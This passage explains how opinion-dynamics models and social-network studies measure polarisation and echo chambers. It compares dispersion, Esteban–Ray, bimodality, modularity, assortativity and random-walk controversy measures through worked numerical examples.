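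Even in bounded-confidence models, algorithmic bias can reduce polarisation. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds media outlets with fixed opinions to the selection rule of Sîrbu and colleagues. Its simulations started from a real Twitter network of Italian users who argued during Euro 2020 about players taking the knee against racism. Algorithmic bias made this simulated debate less polarised. A feed that favours similar views can also keep moderate users away from extreme sources.

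Whether a feed appears to increase polarisation can also depend on whether it is compared with random contact or with people's own choices. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which some recommenders reduced polarisation and others slightly increased it, as long as agents judged opinions fairly. When agents strongly favoured opinions like their own, polarisation grew under every recommender, but by less than it did from the agents' own biases alone, because the recommenders exposed them to more varied contacts than they would have chosen.

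### Do echo chambers cause polarisation?

Starnini and colleagues conclude that in these models echo chambers "co-occur with polarization rather than directly cause it", because simpler mechanisms produce both. This seems right about how opinions move apart. In the adaptive voter model, the population is evenly divided before any echo chamber exists, and rewiring only sorts people into like-minded groups. In Sasahara's model, opinions can split even if the network is fixed, and the network can segregate without any change in opinions.

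In one model, disagreement lasts only because agents segregate. Kozma and Barrat ran the same influence rule with and without rewiring. They used a softer version of bounded confidence, in which agents whose opinions differ by more than ε still compromise occasionally. When the gap is twice ε, for example, they do so 37 per cent of the time. On a fixed connected network, the agents always reach consensus eventually. With rewiring, a population with a small enough ε splits permanently into separate camps, because agents cut the ties that would have brought them together.

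In the reinforcement model, echo chambers keep two extreme camps from merging, but they do not make the agents extreme. Under repulsion, complete echo chambers would stop the camps from moving further apart.

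## How is polarisation measured from opinions alone?

A claim that a rule or feed increases polarisation depends on how the researcher turned the final opinions into a number. The most common measures use only the opinions, not information about who hears whom.

On an opinion scale with fixed ends, researchers mostly agree that a population is least polarised when everyone holds the same opinion and most polarised when two equal camps hold opposite extremes, as Starnini and colleagues report. There is no agreed ranking of the cases in between. In these cases, opinions can be far apart without forming clear camps, or form clear camps that are close together, so researchers have to decide whether distance or division matters more.

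Suppose people give their opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. In one population, equal numbers hold each of the eleven opinions. In a second, half hold 3 and half hold 7. Either could reasonably be called more polarised, the first because more of its people are far apart, and the second because it has two clear camps, even though they are only 4 points apart.

### Four principles and nine senses

DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, chose four measures of polarisation, each for a feature of public opinion that would make agreement in the centre harder or political conflict between groups more likely. Dispersion is how widely opinions are spread. Bimodality is how far they cluster around two peaks, with few people in between who could broker a compromise. Constraint is how closely opinions on different issues go together, and consolidation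 is how closely opinions follow social identities. A single question is enough to measure dispersion and bimodality, but constraint requires several questions, and consolidation requires knowing who belongs to which group.

*Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes nine senses in which opinions on a single scale can be polarised. The table gives these measures for the two populations, with distances as shares of the scale's length.

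| Sense | What it measures | Even spread | Camps at 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Distance from the lowest opinion to the highest | 1 | 0.4 |
| Dispersion | Twice the average distance from the mean | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Coverage | Share of possible opinions that somebody holds | 1 | 0.18 |
| Regionalisation | Number of empty stretches of the scale | 0 | 3 |
| Community fragmentation | Number of groups | 1 | 2 |
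| Distinctness | How few people are between groups | – | 1 |
| Group divergence | Distance between group averages | – | 0.4 |
| Group consensus | Agreement inside groups | – | 1 |
| Size parity | How equal the groups are in size | – | 1 |

The evenly spread opinions are more polarised in the senses of spread, dispersion and coverage, while the two camps are more polarised in the senses of regionalisation and fragmentation. The other four senses do not apply to the evenly spread opinions, because they form only one group.

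For any two of these senses, a change in opinions can raise one without raising the other. Bimodality combines at least three of them, so Bramson and colleagues warn that two researchers can disagree about whether bimodality has increased in the same data. One may point out that the camps have moved apart, and the other that more people now hold views in between.

Researchers can disagree about whether a higher value of a measure means more polarisation or less. In the 2016 paper, more coverage means more polarisation, because a wide variety of views is the opposite of convergence. But *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) treats less coverage as more polarisation, because polarised factions hold narrow sets of beliefs.

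### Distance between opinions

The usual measure of dispersion is the standard deviation. Let p_i be the share of people with opinion x_i, x̄ the average opinion and L the length of the scale. The normalised version is

SD = (2/L) √[Σ p_i (x_i − x̄)²]

It is 0 in consensus and 1 when two equal camps hold opposite extremes. An alternative is the normalised mean absolute difference, which is based on the average distance between two randomly chosen people:

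MAD = (2/L) Σ_i Σ_j p_i p_j |x_i − x_j|

This takes longer to compute in a large population, but it does not require calculating an average opinion. Starnini and colleagues point out that it could therefore work for opinions written as text, since one can define a distance between two texts but not always a meaningful average.

Both measures rank the even spread as more polarised than the camps at 3 and 7. Its normalised standard deviation is 0.63, against 0.40 for the camps, and its mean absolute difference is 0.73, against 0.40. Starnini and colleagues suggest using an even spread as the dividing line between consensus and polarisation, which on a continuous scale means a normalised standard deviation of about 0.58. By that standard, two equal camps count as polarised only if they are more than 58 per cent of the scale apart.

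Dispersion can also fall while camps are forming. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) criticises variance (the square of the standard deviation) because it falls when people with nearby opinions merge into a tighter cluster.

### What the Esteban–Ray index rewards

In 1994 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index that gives extra weight to large groups. They were studying income, and argued that distance from others matters more when people also identify with a group of their own. In the normalised form that Starnini and colleagues give, the index is

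Pol_α = (2^(1+α)/L) Σ_i Σ_j p_i^(1+α) p_j |x_i − x_j|

The exponent α is unrelated to the α in the reinforcement model. At α = 0, the index is the mean absolute difference. At higher values, it multiplies each person's distance from others by (2p_i)^α, where p_i is the share of the population holding exactly that person's opinion. An opinion held by half the population keeps its full weight, and rarer opinions lose weight.

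In the even spread, each opinion has a share of 1/11, so at α = 1 the index multiplies 0.73 by 2/11. In the population with two camps, each opinion has a share of 1/2, so the factor is 1. This reverses the order:

| Measure | Even spread | Camps at 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The two populations have the same polarisation index at α ≈ 0.35. Below that value the evenly spread population scores higher, and above it the population split into two camps does.

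The same disagreement between measures can arise within a single simulation. In the earlier bounded-confidence example, agents at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 with ε = 0.25 moved to 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The normalised standard deviation fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, but the Esteban–Ray index with α = 1 rose from 0.33 to 0.56.

The index works only if people are already sorted into groups. Suppose 50 simulated agents hold exactly 3 and 50 hold exactly 7. At α = 1 the index is 0.40. If tiny random differences are added so that no two agents hold exactly the same opinion, each opinion has a share of 1/100. The index then drops to about 0.008, although the population has hardly changed, because the formula treats every agent as a group of one.

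Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004), in *Polarization*, solved this by replacing the shares with a smooth density f(x), which describes how many people hold opinions near x:

P_α = ∬ f(x)^(1+α) f(y) |x − y| dx dy

The range of α follows from conditions that a measure of polarisation should meet. One is that squeezing a single clump of opinions towards its centre must not increase polarisation. Halving the clump's width doubles the density and halves all the distances, which multiplies P_α by 2^(α−1), so α cannot exceed 1. Another is that, with three separate clumps, squeezing the two outer ones must not reduce polarisation. This rules out α = 0, because squeezing would then reduce polarisation by shortening the distances inside those clumps. Together, the conditions leave values from 0.25 to 1.

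Changing α within that range can still reverse which of two populations scores as more polarised. Suppose one population has opinions spread evenly from 0 to 10, and another has two equal camps spread evenly over 2 to 4 and 6 to 8. At α = 0.25, the even spread scores higher, with 1.87 against 1.65 for the camps. At α = 1, the camps score higher, with 0.58 against 0.33. Duclos and colleagues accept that their theorem does not rank every pair of populations. The conclusion of a study that reports the index for only one value of α may therefore depend on that value.

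A more recent measure starts from the effort needed to reach agreement. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, look for the point y on a scale from 0 to 1 at which everyone could agree at the lowest total cost. If m_i is the number of people at x_i, the measure is

MEC = minimum over y of Σ m_i^α |x_i − y|^β

A larger α again gives more weight to large groups, and a larger β gives more weight to big changes of opinion. With both at 1, the total distance people move is smallest if they meet at the median. For example, if 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1, they move least by meeting at 0.8, for a total of 26. With the same settings, the measure as a share of its highest possible value is 0.55 for the even spread and 0.40 for the camps at 3 and 7. With α = 2 and β = 1.15, the camps score higher, at 0.35 against 0.09 for the even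 spread.

Aranda and colleagues compared several measures with the judgments of sixty polarisation researchers, who had rated fifteen invented distributions for an earlier study. With exponents α = 2 and β = 1.15, their measure had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with the researchers' ranking, so the two agreed on the order of roughly 99 of the 105 pairs of distributions. The best version of the Esteban–Ray index did equally well, and two measures that give no extra weight to larger groups did worse. This suggests that experts consider group size as well as distance. However, the exponents were probably chosen to fit these same ratings, and a combined ranking does not show that the sixty researchers agreed.

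Because the Esteban–Ray index gives extra weight to large groups, it can also fall when someone moves to a more extreme opinion. Suppose 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, and one of the 60 moves to 1. The standard deviation rises, but the index with α = 1 falls from 0.480 to 0.476, because the larger group has lost a member and a group of one adds very little to the index.

### Tests for two peaks

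DiMaggio and colleagues measure bimodality with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. With 3 subtracted, kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and −2 for two equal camps. It works poorly when the camps differ in size. If 90 per cent of people are at 3 and 10 per cent are at 7, kurtosis is about +5, which would normally indicate a single sharp peak.

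The bimodality coefficient corrects for this by adding skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is:

BC = (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient uses the full kurtosis, without subtracting 3. An even spread of opinions on a continuous scale gives a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.56, and researchers usually treat anything higher as bimodal. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024), for example, uses this threshold to decide whether a simulated population is polarised.

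In a large population, any two camps give a bimodality coefficient of 1, even if they are close together or unequal in size. The coefficient can also be high when there are no camps. If 70 per cent of people are at 0, 20 per cent at 1 and 10 per cent at 2, it is 0.82, although there is only one peak and everyone is at the same end of the scale. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues found the same problem in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) when they tested five measures on artificial data. One remedy is to report balance as well. Balance is the number of people on the smaller side of neutral divided by the number on the larger side, which is 0 in this example.

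Two other measures in their comparison use the shape of the histogram. Distance from unimodality is the largest rise between neighbouring bars moving outward from the tallest bar. If there is only one peak, there is no rise and the measure is 0. Van der Eijk's agreement index depends on whether empty categories lie between occupied ones or outside them. Di Martino and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is full agreement, 0.5 is an even spread and 1 is maximal polarisation.

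| Measure | Even spread | Camps at 3 and 7 | Camps at 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from unimodality | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Van der Eijk's index, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 |

Van der Eijk's index depends strongly on the distance between camps, so it scores the camps at 3 and 7 as closer to agreement than the even spread. Camps at 2 and 8 would score 0.58 and count as polarised.

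Hartigan's dip test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution, and tests whether a gap that size could be due to chance. According to *Z-Dip* (2025), the test rejects even single-peaked distributions in large samples, probably because rounding and other small irregularities become statistically significant. In simulations, where the modeller can add as many agents as the computer allows, a significant result may show only that the population was large. To address this, *Z-Dip* converts the gap into a standardised score, which can describe how far a distribution departs from a single peak.

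### Counting camps

The number of camps is the obvious measure of fragmentation, but it gives a group of three agents the same weight as a group of three thousand. The effective number of opinions takes size into account:

N_eff = 1/Σ p_i²

If p_i is the share of agents holding opinion i, the sum Σ p_i² is the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold the same opinion, and its reciprocal is the effective number of opinions. An even spread over 11 opinions gives 11, and two equal camps give 2. If 98 per cent of agents are in one cluster and 1 per cent in each of two others, a simple count gives 3 clusters, but the effective number is only 1.04. The tiny edge clusters in bounded-confidence models therefore add very little to the effective number.

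Neither count depends on the distance between opinions, which can change which population appears closer to consensus. Starnini and colleagues compare two populations on a scale of −1, 0 and +1. In the first, 85 per cent are at −1 and 15 per cent at +1. In the second, 80 per cent are at 0 and 10 per cent at each end. The first seems closer to consensus by effective number (1.34 against 1.52). The second seems closer by standard deviation (0.45 against 0.71), because the minority in the first is as far from the majority as the scale allows.

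When opinions do not form exact clusters, the researcher also has to decide what counts as a group. Bramson and colleagues count the peaks in a histogram, which can make a small change look large. In American survey data from 1996, the share calling themselves conservative rose by about two percentage points and overtook the share calling themselves slightly conservative. This created a second peak, so the count went from one group to two.

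### Several issues and labelled groups

A population can be highly polarised on every issue without splitting into two opposed sides. DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a population in which everyone holds an extreme view on every issue, each chosen by coin toss. Opinion on each issue is as polarised as possible, but people who disagree on one issue have an even chance of agreeing on the next. They expect such a society to face gridlock rather than civil strife.

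The simplest measure of issue alignment is the correlation between opinions on two issues. It is close to 0 in the coin-tossing population, and 1 or −1 if one opinion perfectly predicts the other. For more than two issues, DiMaggio and colleagues use Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to a set of questions vary together. Alpha also depends on the number of questions. If all questions have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, alpha is 0.33 for two questions and 0.71 for ten. Comparisons therefore need to use the same number of questions.

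Correlation does not measure how far apart people are. If half the population is at 4.9 on both issues and half is at 5.1, the correlation is 1, although everyone nearly agrees. A study of alignment should therefore also report dispersion or extremeness (the average distance from neutral).

Group distance is usually the difference between the average opinions of labelled groups, such as supporters of two parties. It cannot be read from the overall distribution of opinions. If half a population is at 3 and half at 7, each party may hold one of those opinions, or both parties may be split evenly between them. The distance between the parties is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. DiMaggio and colleagues also look at how opinions are distributed within each group, since a divided group finds it harder to act as one side in a conflict.

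The group labels must come from something other than the opinions being measured. If a researcher divides the even spread at its midpoint and leaves out those at 5, the two sides have averages of 2 and 8. The distance between these averages is 6, compared with 4 for the camps at 3 and 7, even though the two sides exist only because the researcher divided the opinions.

### Which measure suits which model?

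Bounded-confidence models without noise end in exact clusters, so the effective number of opinions describes them well. The distance between the largest clusters should be reported too, because the effective number is the same whether two clusters are just over ε apart or at opposite ends of the scale. In Hegselmann–Krause runs, Bramson and colleagues find that polarisation increases in only two of their nine senses, distinctness and group consensus. Spread, coverage and the number of groups all fall as agents move together.

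In the repulsion model with a single threshold, the camps in a lasting split are always at 0 and 1, so the standard deviation depends only on their relative sizes. Scaled to a maximum of 1, it is 0.6 for a split of 90 to 10 per cent and 1 for an equal split. Holme and Newman's model uses labels with no order, such as religions, so the only meaningful measures are the number of groups and their sizes.

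The Friedkin–Johnsen model rarely produces exact clusters, and its opinions can move closer together while their distribution develops two peaks, as in Friedkin's simulation. Dispersion then falls while bimodality rises, so reporting only one of them would be misleading.

The opinion scale in the reinforcement model has no ends, so dispersion cannot be normalised by the scale's length. Dispersion can also rise when everyone moves to the same side, because active agents become more extreme than inactive ones. With the earlier parameters, the estimated final opinions in this one-sided case have a standard deviation of about 1.2, twice the starting value. Their bimodality coefficient is about 0.76, well above the usual threshold, although there is only one camp. The share of agents on each side of neutral distinguishes this outcome from polarisation. In the version with several topics, the correlation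 between topics is also needed to tell two opposed camps from four.

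## How are segregation and echo chambers measured in a network?

Measures based on opinions alone cannot detect an echo chamber, so other measures use the network. Some require every agent's opinion as well as the ties between agents, while others infer the camps from the ties alone.

One small network is enough to compare them. Six agents form two triangles. Within a triangle everyone hears everyone, and a single tie joins the triangles, which makes seven two-way ties in total. Three agents hold −1 and three hold +1, in one of two arrangements:

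- **Sorted:** everyone in the first triangle holds −1, and everyone in the second holds +1.
- **Mixed:** the first triangle has two agents at +1 and one at −1, and the second has the reverse. The joining tie runs from an agent at +1 to an agent at −1.

The variance of opinions is 1 in both cases, and the triangles are equally separate. But only the sorted triangles are echo chambers, because in the mixed arrangement no agent has more neighbours who agree with it than disagree.

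### Counting ties between camps

The simplest measure is the E–I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988. If E is the number of ties between camps (external) and I the number inside them (internal), then

E–I index = (E − I)/(E + I)

The index runs from −1, when all ties are inside the camps, to +1, when all ties are between them. The sorted arrangement has one external tie and six internal ones, so its index is −0.71. The mixed arrangement has five external ties and two internal ones, so its index is +0.43. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) instead defines the index as the ratio E/I, which would give 0.17 for the sorted arrangement and 2.5 for the mixed one, so it is worth checking which version a study uses.

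The E–I index depends on the sizes of the opinion groups. If 10 agents hold one opinion, 90 hold another and ties form at random, about 82 per cent of ties join agents who agree. The index is then about −0.64, even though no agent prefers ties to those who agree with it.

Modularity corrects for this by subtracting the share of internal ties expected by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A_ij − k_i k_j/(2m)]

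The sum covers all pairs i and j in the same camp. A_ij is 1 if the two agents have a tie and 0 otherwise, k_i is the number of ties agent i has, and m is the total number of ties. The second term is the value expected if all agents kept their number of ties but connected at random. In both arrangements, each camp has half of all tie ends, so the expected share of internal ties is 1/2. Subtracting this from the actual share gives a modularity of 6/7 − 1/2 = 0.36 for the sorted arrangement and 2/7 − 1/2 = −0.21 for the mixed one.

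With two equally connected camps, modularity cannot exceed 0.5, even if no ties join them. The assortativity coefficient removes this limit by dividing modularity by its largest possible value, which is 1 minus the expected share. This gives 0.71 and −0.43. For opinions on a continuous scale, assortativity is the correlation between the opinions at the two ends of a tie, counting every tie in both directions.

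### Comparing agents with their neighbours

Assortativity looks at one tie at a time, but an agent in an echo chamber hears a whole set of similar opinions. Another common measure is therefore the correlation between an agent's own opinion x_i and the average opinion of its neighbours:

neighbour average of i = (1/k_i) Σ_j A_ij x_j

In the sorted arrangement, the four agents without a tie to the other triangle hear only their own opinion. The other two hear an average of −1/3 or +1/3, which is still on their own side of neutral. The correlation is 0.93 in this arrangement and −0.73 in the mixed one, where agents mostly hear the opposite view. Researchers also often plot the two quantities against each other. Two echo chambers then appear as two clusters of points, one with both values negative and one with both positive.

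The correlation between agents' opinions and the average opinion of their neighbours can be strong even when agents hear only slightly more from their own side than from the other. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions of −1 and +1, and each agent has 100 neighbours, each with a 55 per cent chance of sharing its opinion. Assortativity is only 0.1. But the average of 100 neighbours varies little by chance, so even this slight lean produces a correlation of about 0.71, and more neighbours would raise it further. The correlation measures how reliably neighbours lean towards an agent's own view, so a study also needs to report how far they lean.

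Assortativity and the neighbour correlation, like the correlation between opinions on two issues, do not depend on how far apart the camps are. Both would stay the same if the sorted triangles held opinions of 0.49 and 0.51 instead of −1 and +1.

### Adding up disagreement along ties

One measure that does depend on distance is disagreement, the weighted sum of squared differences across ties that Dandekar and colleagues used:

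D = Σ w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

If every tie has a weight of 1, D is 4 in the sorted arrangement, where only the joining tie connects different opinions. D rises to 20 in the mixed arrangement, where five ties connect different opinions.

A low disagreement value can mean either that everyone agrees or that those who disagree have no ties to each other. This is a problem when authors use disagreement to measure polarisation. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of such measures, defines polarisation as the average distance between users, counting unconnected pairs as zero. By that definition, the mixed arrangement scores 0.56 and the sorted one 0.11, so the two echo chambers count as much less polarised.

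A similar problem affects measures of affective polarisation. *Estimating affective polarization on a social network* describes a test in which opinions and hostility stayed the same while ties between two communities became sparser. Three existing measures fell as the communities separated, so the most divided network received the lowest polarisation scores.

Comparing disagreement with the variance of opinions removes the ambiguity. In the example, the average squared difference across a tie is 4/7 when the agents are sorted and 20/7 when they are mixed. If ties were unrelated to opinions, it would be about twice the variance, or 2. Subtracting the actual figure from 2 and dividing by 2 gives 0.71 for the sorted agents and −0.43 for the mixed ones, which equals the assortativity coefficient in each case.

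### Combining opinion distance and network distance

Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023), in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, wanted one number that rises both when opinions move apart and when the network makes it harder to get from one opinion to another. Their measure is

δ = √[(o⁺ − o⁻)ᵀ L† (o⁺ − o⁻)]

o⁺ lists the positive opinions, with 0 for everyone else, and o⁻ does the same for the absolute values of the negative opinions. L is the network's Laplacian, a table with each agent's number of ties on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of agents with a tie. L† is its pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that L has.

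The formula is easier to picture as a flow in which each agent at +1 sends out one unit and each agent at −1 takes one in. The flow spreads over the ties in the way that minimises the sum of the squared flows along them. The measure δ is the square root of that sum.

When the triangles are sorted, all three units must cross the joining tie, which adds 9 to the total. Four other ties carry one unit each, so the total is 13 and δ is 3.61. In the mixed arrangement, only one unit has to cross because each triangle contains both opinions, so the total is 7/3 and δ is 1.53. If all opinions were half as strong, both values of δ would halve. If a neutral agent stood between the sorted triangles, the flow would have to cross two ties instead of one, and δ would rise to 4.69.

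Hohmann and colleagues tested the measure on artificial networks, changing one feature at a time:

- They moved opinions from the centre to the extremes on a random network. The measure rose almost fourfold, while assortativity and a random-walk measure did not change significantly.
- They kept extreme opinions and gradually separated eight like-minded communities. It rose about fivefold. Assortativity responded mostly to the early, small changes and hardly distinguished weak communities from strong ones.
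- They let each community keep ties only to those with the most similar opinions, first seven others and finally two. It tripled, while assortativity stayed close to its maximum of 1 throughout.

The third test is the most useful, because measures based only on direct neighbours can miss how communities are arranged. In a chain of communities running from one extreme to the other, opposing opinions may be many steps apart even though each community has ties to the next.

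δ does not depend on the average opinion, which the pseudo-inverse removes, so a gap of 0.4 counts the same whether it lies across the neutral point or entirely on one side of it. δ also grows without limit as the only tie between two parts of a network weakens. It applies only to connected networks, so it cannot be used on the final state of adaptive models that split a network into separate components.

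### Inferring the camps from the ties

On social media, researchers often know who shares whose posts but not what everyone thinks. In *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) therefore build a network of the users who discuss a topic, divide it into two sides with few ties between them, and measure how separate the sides are. They tried this on 20 Twitter topics. Half were controversial, such as an Indian ban on beef, and half were not, such as a One Direction concert.

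Their best measure, Random Walk Controversy, is about how likely a user is to come across popular accounts on the other side. The best-connected agents on each side count as influential. A walk starts at a random agent and follows ties at random until it reaches an influential agent on either side. The score is

RWC = P_AA P_BB − P_AB P_BA

Salloum and colleagues use P_AB for the probability that a walk ends on side B if it started on side A. Emamgholizadeh, Nourizade and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks*, reverse the condition, so that P_AB is the probability that a walk started in A if it ended in B. In both versions the score simplifies to P_AA + P_BB − 1. It is 1 if no walk changes sides, 0 if walks are as likely to cross as to stay, and negative if they usually cross.

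*Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016) uses a version in which the walk sometimes jumps back to a random agent on its starting side. The paper aims to find the new ties that would lower the score most.

In the six-agent network, the two triangles are the obvious sides. If each side has one influential agent, those are the two agents at the ends of the tie that joins the triangles. If a walk that starts at an influential agent ends there immediately, every walk ends in the triangle where it started, because any other walk must reach that triangle's influential agent before it can leave. RWC is therefore 1, its maximum. It is the same in both arrangements because the calculation doesn't use the opinions.

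Defining the sides by opinion, with agents at +1 on one side and agents at −1 on the other, changes the result for the mixed arrangement. One of the three agents on each side is in the other side's triangle, so its walks end at the other side's influential agent. P_AA and P_BB are then both 2/3, and RWC is 1/3. The score is still positive, although the agents mostly hear opposing opinions, because it depends only on which influential agent a walk reaches, not on the agents it passes through.

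Salloum and colleagues describe two other measures that use the same division into sides. Dipole polarisation fixes the best-connected agents on one side at −1 and those on the other at +1, while everyone else repeatedly adopts the average of their neighbours' values. This amounts to the DeGroot model with a few stubborn agents. The score is half the distance between the average positive and average negative value, reduced if the groups differ in size. Betweenness centrality controversy is based on the number of shortest paths that use each tie. In the six-agent network, nine shortest paths use the joining tie, compared with at most four for any other.

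### What happens at the boundary

A network can divide into two groups that don't oppose each other. *Caracterização de Padrões Estruturais de Redes Polarizadas*, by Guerra and Meira, compares a network of American political blogs with a network of one author's Facebook friends. Both had two close-knit groups, which were Republican and Democratic blogs in the first network and friends from work and from university in the second.

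The difference was among those who belonged to both groups. The table shows the share of possible ties that actually existed.

| Network | Inside the groups | Among those in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Facebook friends | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Guerra and Meira suggest that friends who share both a workplace and a university have two reasons to know each other, while two politically neutral bloggers have no extra reason to link to each other. One friendship network is weak evidence, but they found the same low density in three Twitter networks about Brazilian football, American football and Brazil's 2010 election. Earlier research on more than 200 general social networks had found the opposite.

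Guerra, Meira and colleagues (2013), in *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries*, turned the idea of looking at the boundary into a score. An agent is on the boundary if it has at least one tie to the other side and at least one to an internal agent, meaning a member of its own side who has no ties across. If B is the set of boundary agents, the measure is

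P = (1/|B|) Σ [d_i(v)/(d_b(v) + d_i(v)) − 0.5]

where the sum covers every boundary agent v, d_i(v) is its number of ties to internal agents and d_b(v) its number of ties to the other side. The score is positive if boundary agents prefer their own side and negative if they prefer the other. Guerra and colleagues found that popular agents were less common along the boundary in polarised networks.

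Each end of the joining tie has two ties to internal agents and one across, so the boundary measure for the triangles is 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. The value is again the same for both arrangements. If the mixed arrangement is instead divided by opinion, every agent has a tie to the other side, so there are no internal agents and no boundary, and the measure is undefined.

The table collects the results. The last four rows treat the triangles as the two sides.

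| Measure | What it needs | Sorted | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Opinions | 1 | 1 |
| E–I index | Opinions and ties | −0.71 | +0.43 |
| Modularity of opinion groups | Opinions and ties | 0.36 | −0.21 |
| Assortativity | Opinions and ties | 0.71 | −0.43 |
| Neighbour correlation | Opinions and ties | 0.93 | −0.73 |
| Disagreement | Opinions and ties | 4 | 20 |
| Distance δ | Opinions and ties | 3.61 | 1.53 |
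| Modularity of triangles | Ties only | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Random Walk Controversy | Ties only | 1 | 1 |
| Dipole polarisation | Ties only | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary measure | Ties only | 0.17 | 0.17 |

### When ties can stand in for opinions

Measures that use only ties detect segregation. They can support a claim about echo chambers if the ties reveal opinions, as when people repost only what they agree with. Garimella and colleagues therefore used ties to represent endorsement and found retweets the most useful kind. They review an earlier study of Twitter during US midterm elections, in which retweets formed a segregated network but mentions did not, presumably because people also mention those they argue with.

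Researchers can also group users by their opinions instead of inferring camps from a division of the network. *Quantifying Polarization on Twitter* (Darwish, 2020) labelled about 128,000 users as supporting or opposing Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, then calculated RWC between the two groups. The score was about 0.97 when ties measured how similar users were in whom they retweeted, and 0.88 when they measured similarity in hashtags. But only the first 43 users were labelled by hand, and the rest were labelled from their retweets. The first score is therefore partly circular, because both the labels and the ties depend on retweets. The second is less so, because its ties come from hashtags.

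Another option is to record whether each tie is friendly or hostile. *POLE* (Huang, Silva and Singh, 2022) uses random walks whose sign flips whenever they cross a hostile tie, and compares where these walks lead with where ordinary ones do. When hostile ties run only between communities, most short walks stay among friends and the results are similar, which gives a high score, but the results differ when hostile ties are scattered within communities. The method doesn't require dividing the network into sides, and two networks with identical ties but different signs can score differently. In a 2005 network of US House members, Henry Cuellar, a Democrat who describes himself as a moderate, had the lowest score.

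### Why less disagreement can mean more polarisation

So far the opinions have stayed fixed. If agents influence each other, a change in the network also changes their opinions, and disagreement and polarisation can then move in opposite directions.

Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, study this with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Each agent gives its initial opinion s_i a weight of 1 and each neighbour the weight of their tie:

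z_i = (s_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j)/(1 + Σ_j w_ij)

One measure of polarisation, P, is the sum of the squared distances between each agent's opinion and the average opinion, which equals the variance multiplied by the number of agents. P can increase without opinions splitting into two camps.

Their example has three agents with starting opinions of 0, 0 and 1, and a platform that can recommend one tie. A tie between the two who agree changes no opinions, so disagreement is 0 and polarisation stays at 0.667. A tie between the third agent and one of the others moves the third agent to 2/3 and the other to 1/3. Polarisation falls to 0.222, but disagreement rises to 0.111. A platform designed to show users only agreeable content would recommend the first tie, even though the second brings the group closer together.

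Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, explain the trade-off with a conservation law. Once opinions have settled, s = z + Lz, where L is the Laplacian. Squaring both sides, after subtracting the average opinion, gives

P + 2D + C = Σ (s_i − average s)²

C is internal conflict, the sum of squared differences between agents' final and initial opinions. The right-hand side depends only on the initial opinions, so changing the ties can only redistribute the total among the three terms. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022) likewise derives an invariant relation among the polarisation measures used with this model.

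The total for the sorted triangles is 6. The table shows the final values for different weights of the joining tie when all other ties have weight 1.

| Weight of joining tie | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tie) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Cutting a joining tie of weight 1 removes all disagreement and more than doubles polarisation. Above a weight of 2, however, strengthening the tie reduces both, because agents move further from their initial opinions and internal conflict rises to offset the fall. *Disagreement and Polarization in Two-Party Social Networks* (2019) similarly notes that stronger ties between all neighbours can lower both, although minimising polarisation alone does not necessarily make disagreement small.

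Chitra and Musco then add a network administrator, who represents a platform's algorithm. After opinions settle, the administrator adjusts the weights of ties to reduce disagreement, without changing each user's total interaction. Opinions settle again, and the process repeats. Chitra and Musco ran this model on a Twitter network of 548 users and a Reddit network of 556. When the administrator could change the weights by up to half (by a measure based on squared weights), polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement also rose, even though the administrator was trying to reduce it, because it chooses weights that suit the current opinions, and those opinions then move apart.

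Such large factors are possible only because both simulated populations started close to consensus. Chitra and Musco show how fragile this state can be with two equal communities whose initial opinions are −1 and +1. If each agent has an average of c ties to the other community, the share of the initial polarisation that remains is about

1/(2c + 1)²

With ten such ties per agent, 0.2 per cent remains, compared with 11 per cent, about 49 times as much, when there is only one. The number of ties inside the communities makes no difference in this calculation.

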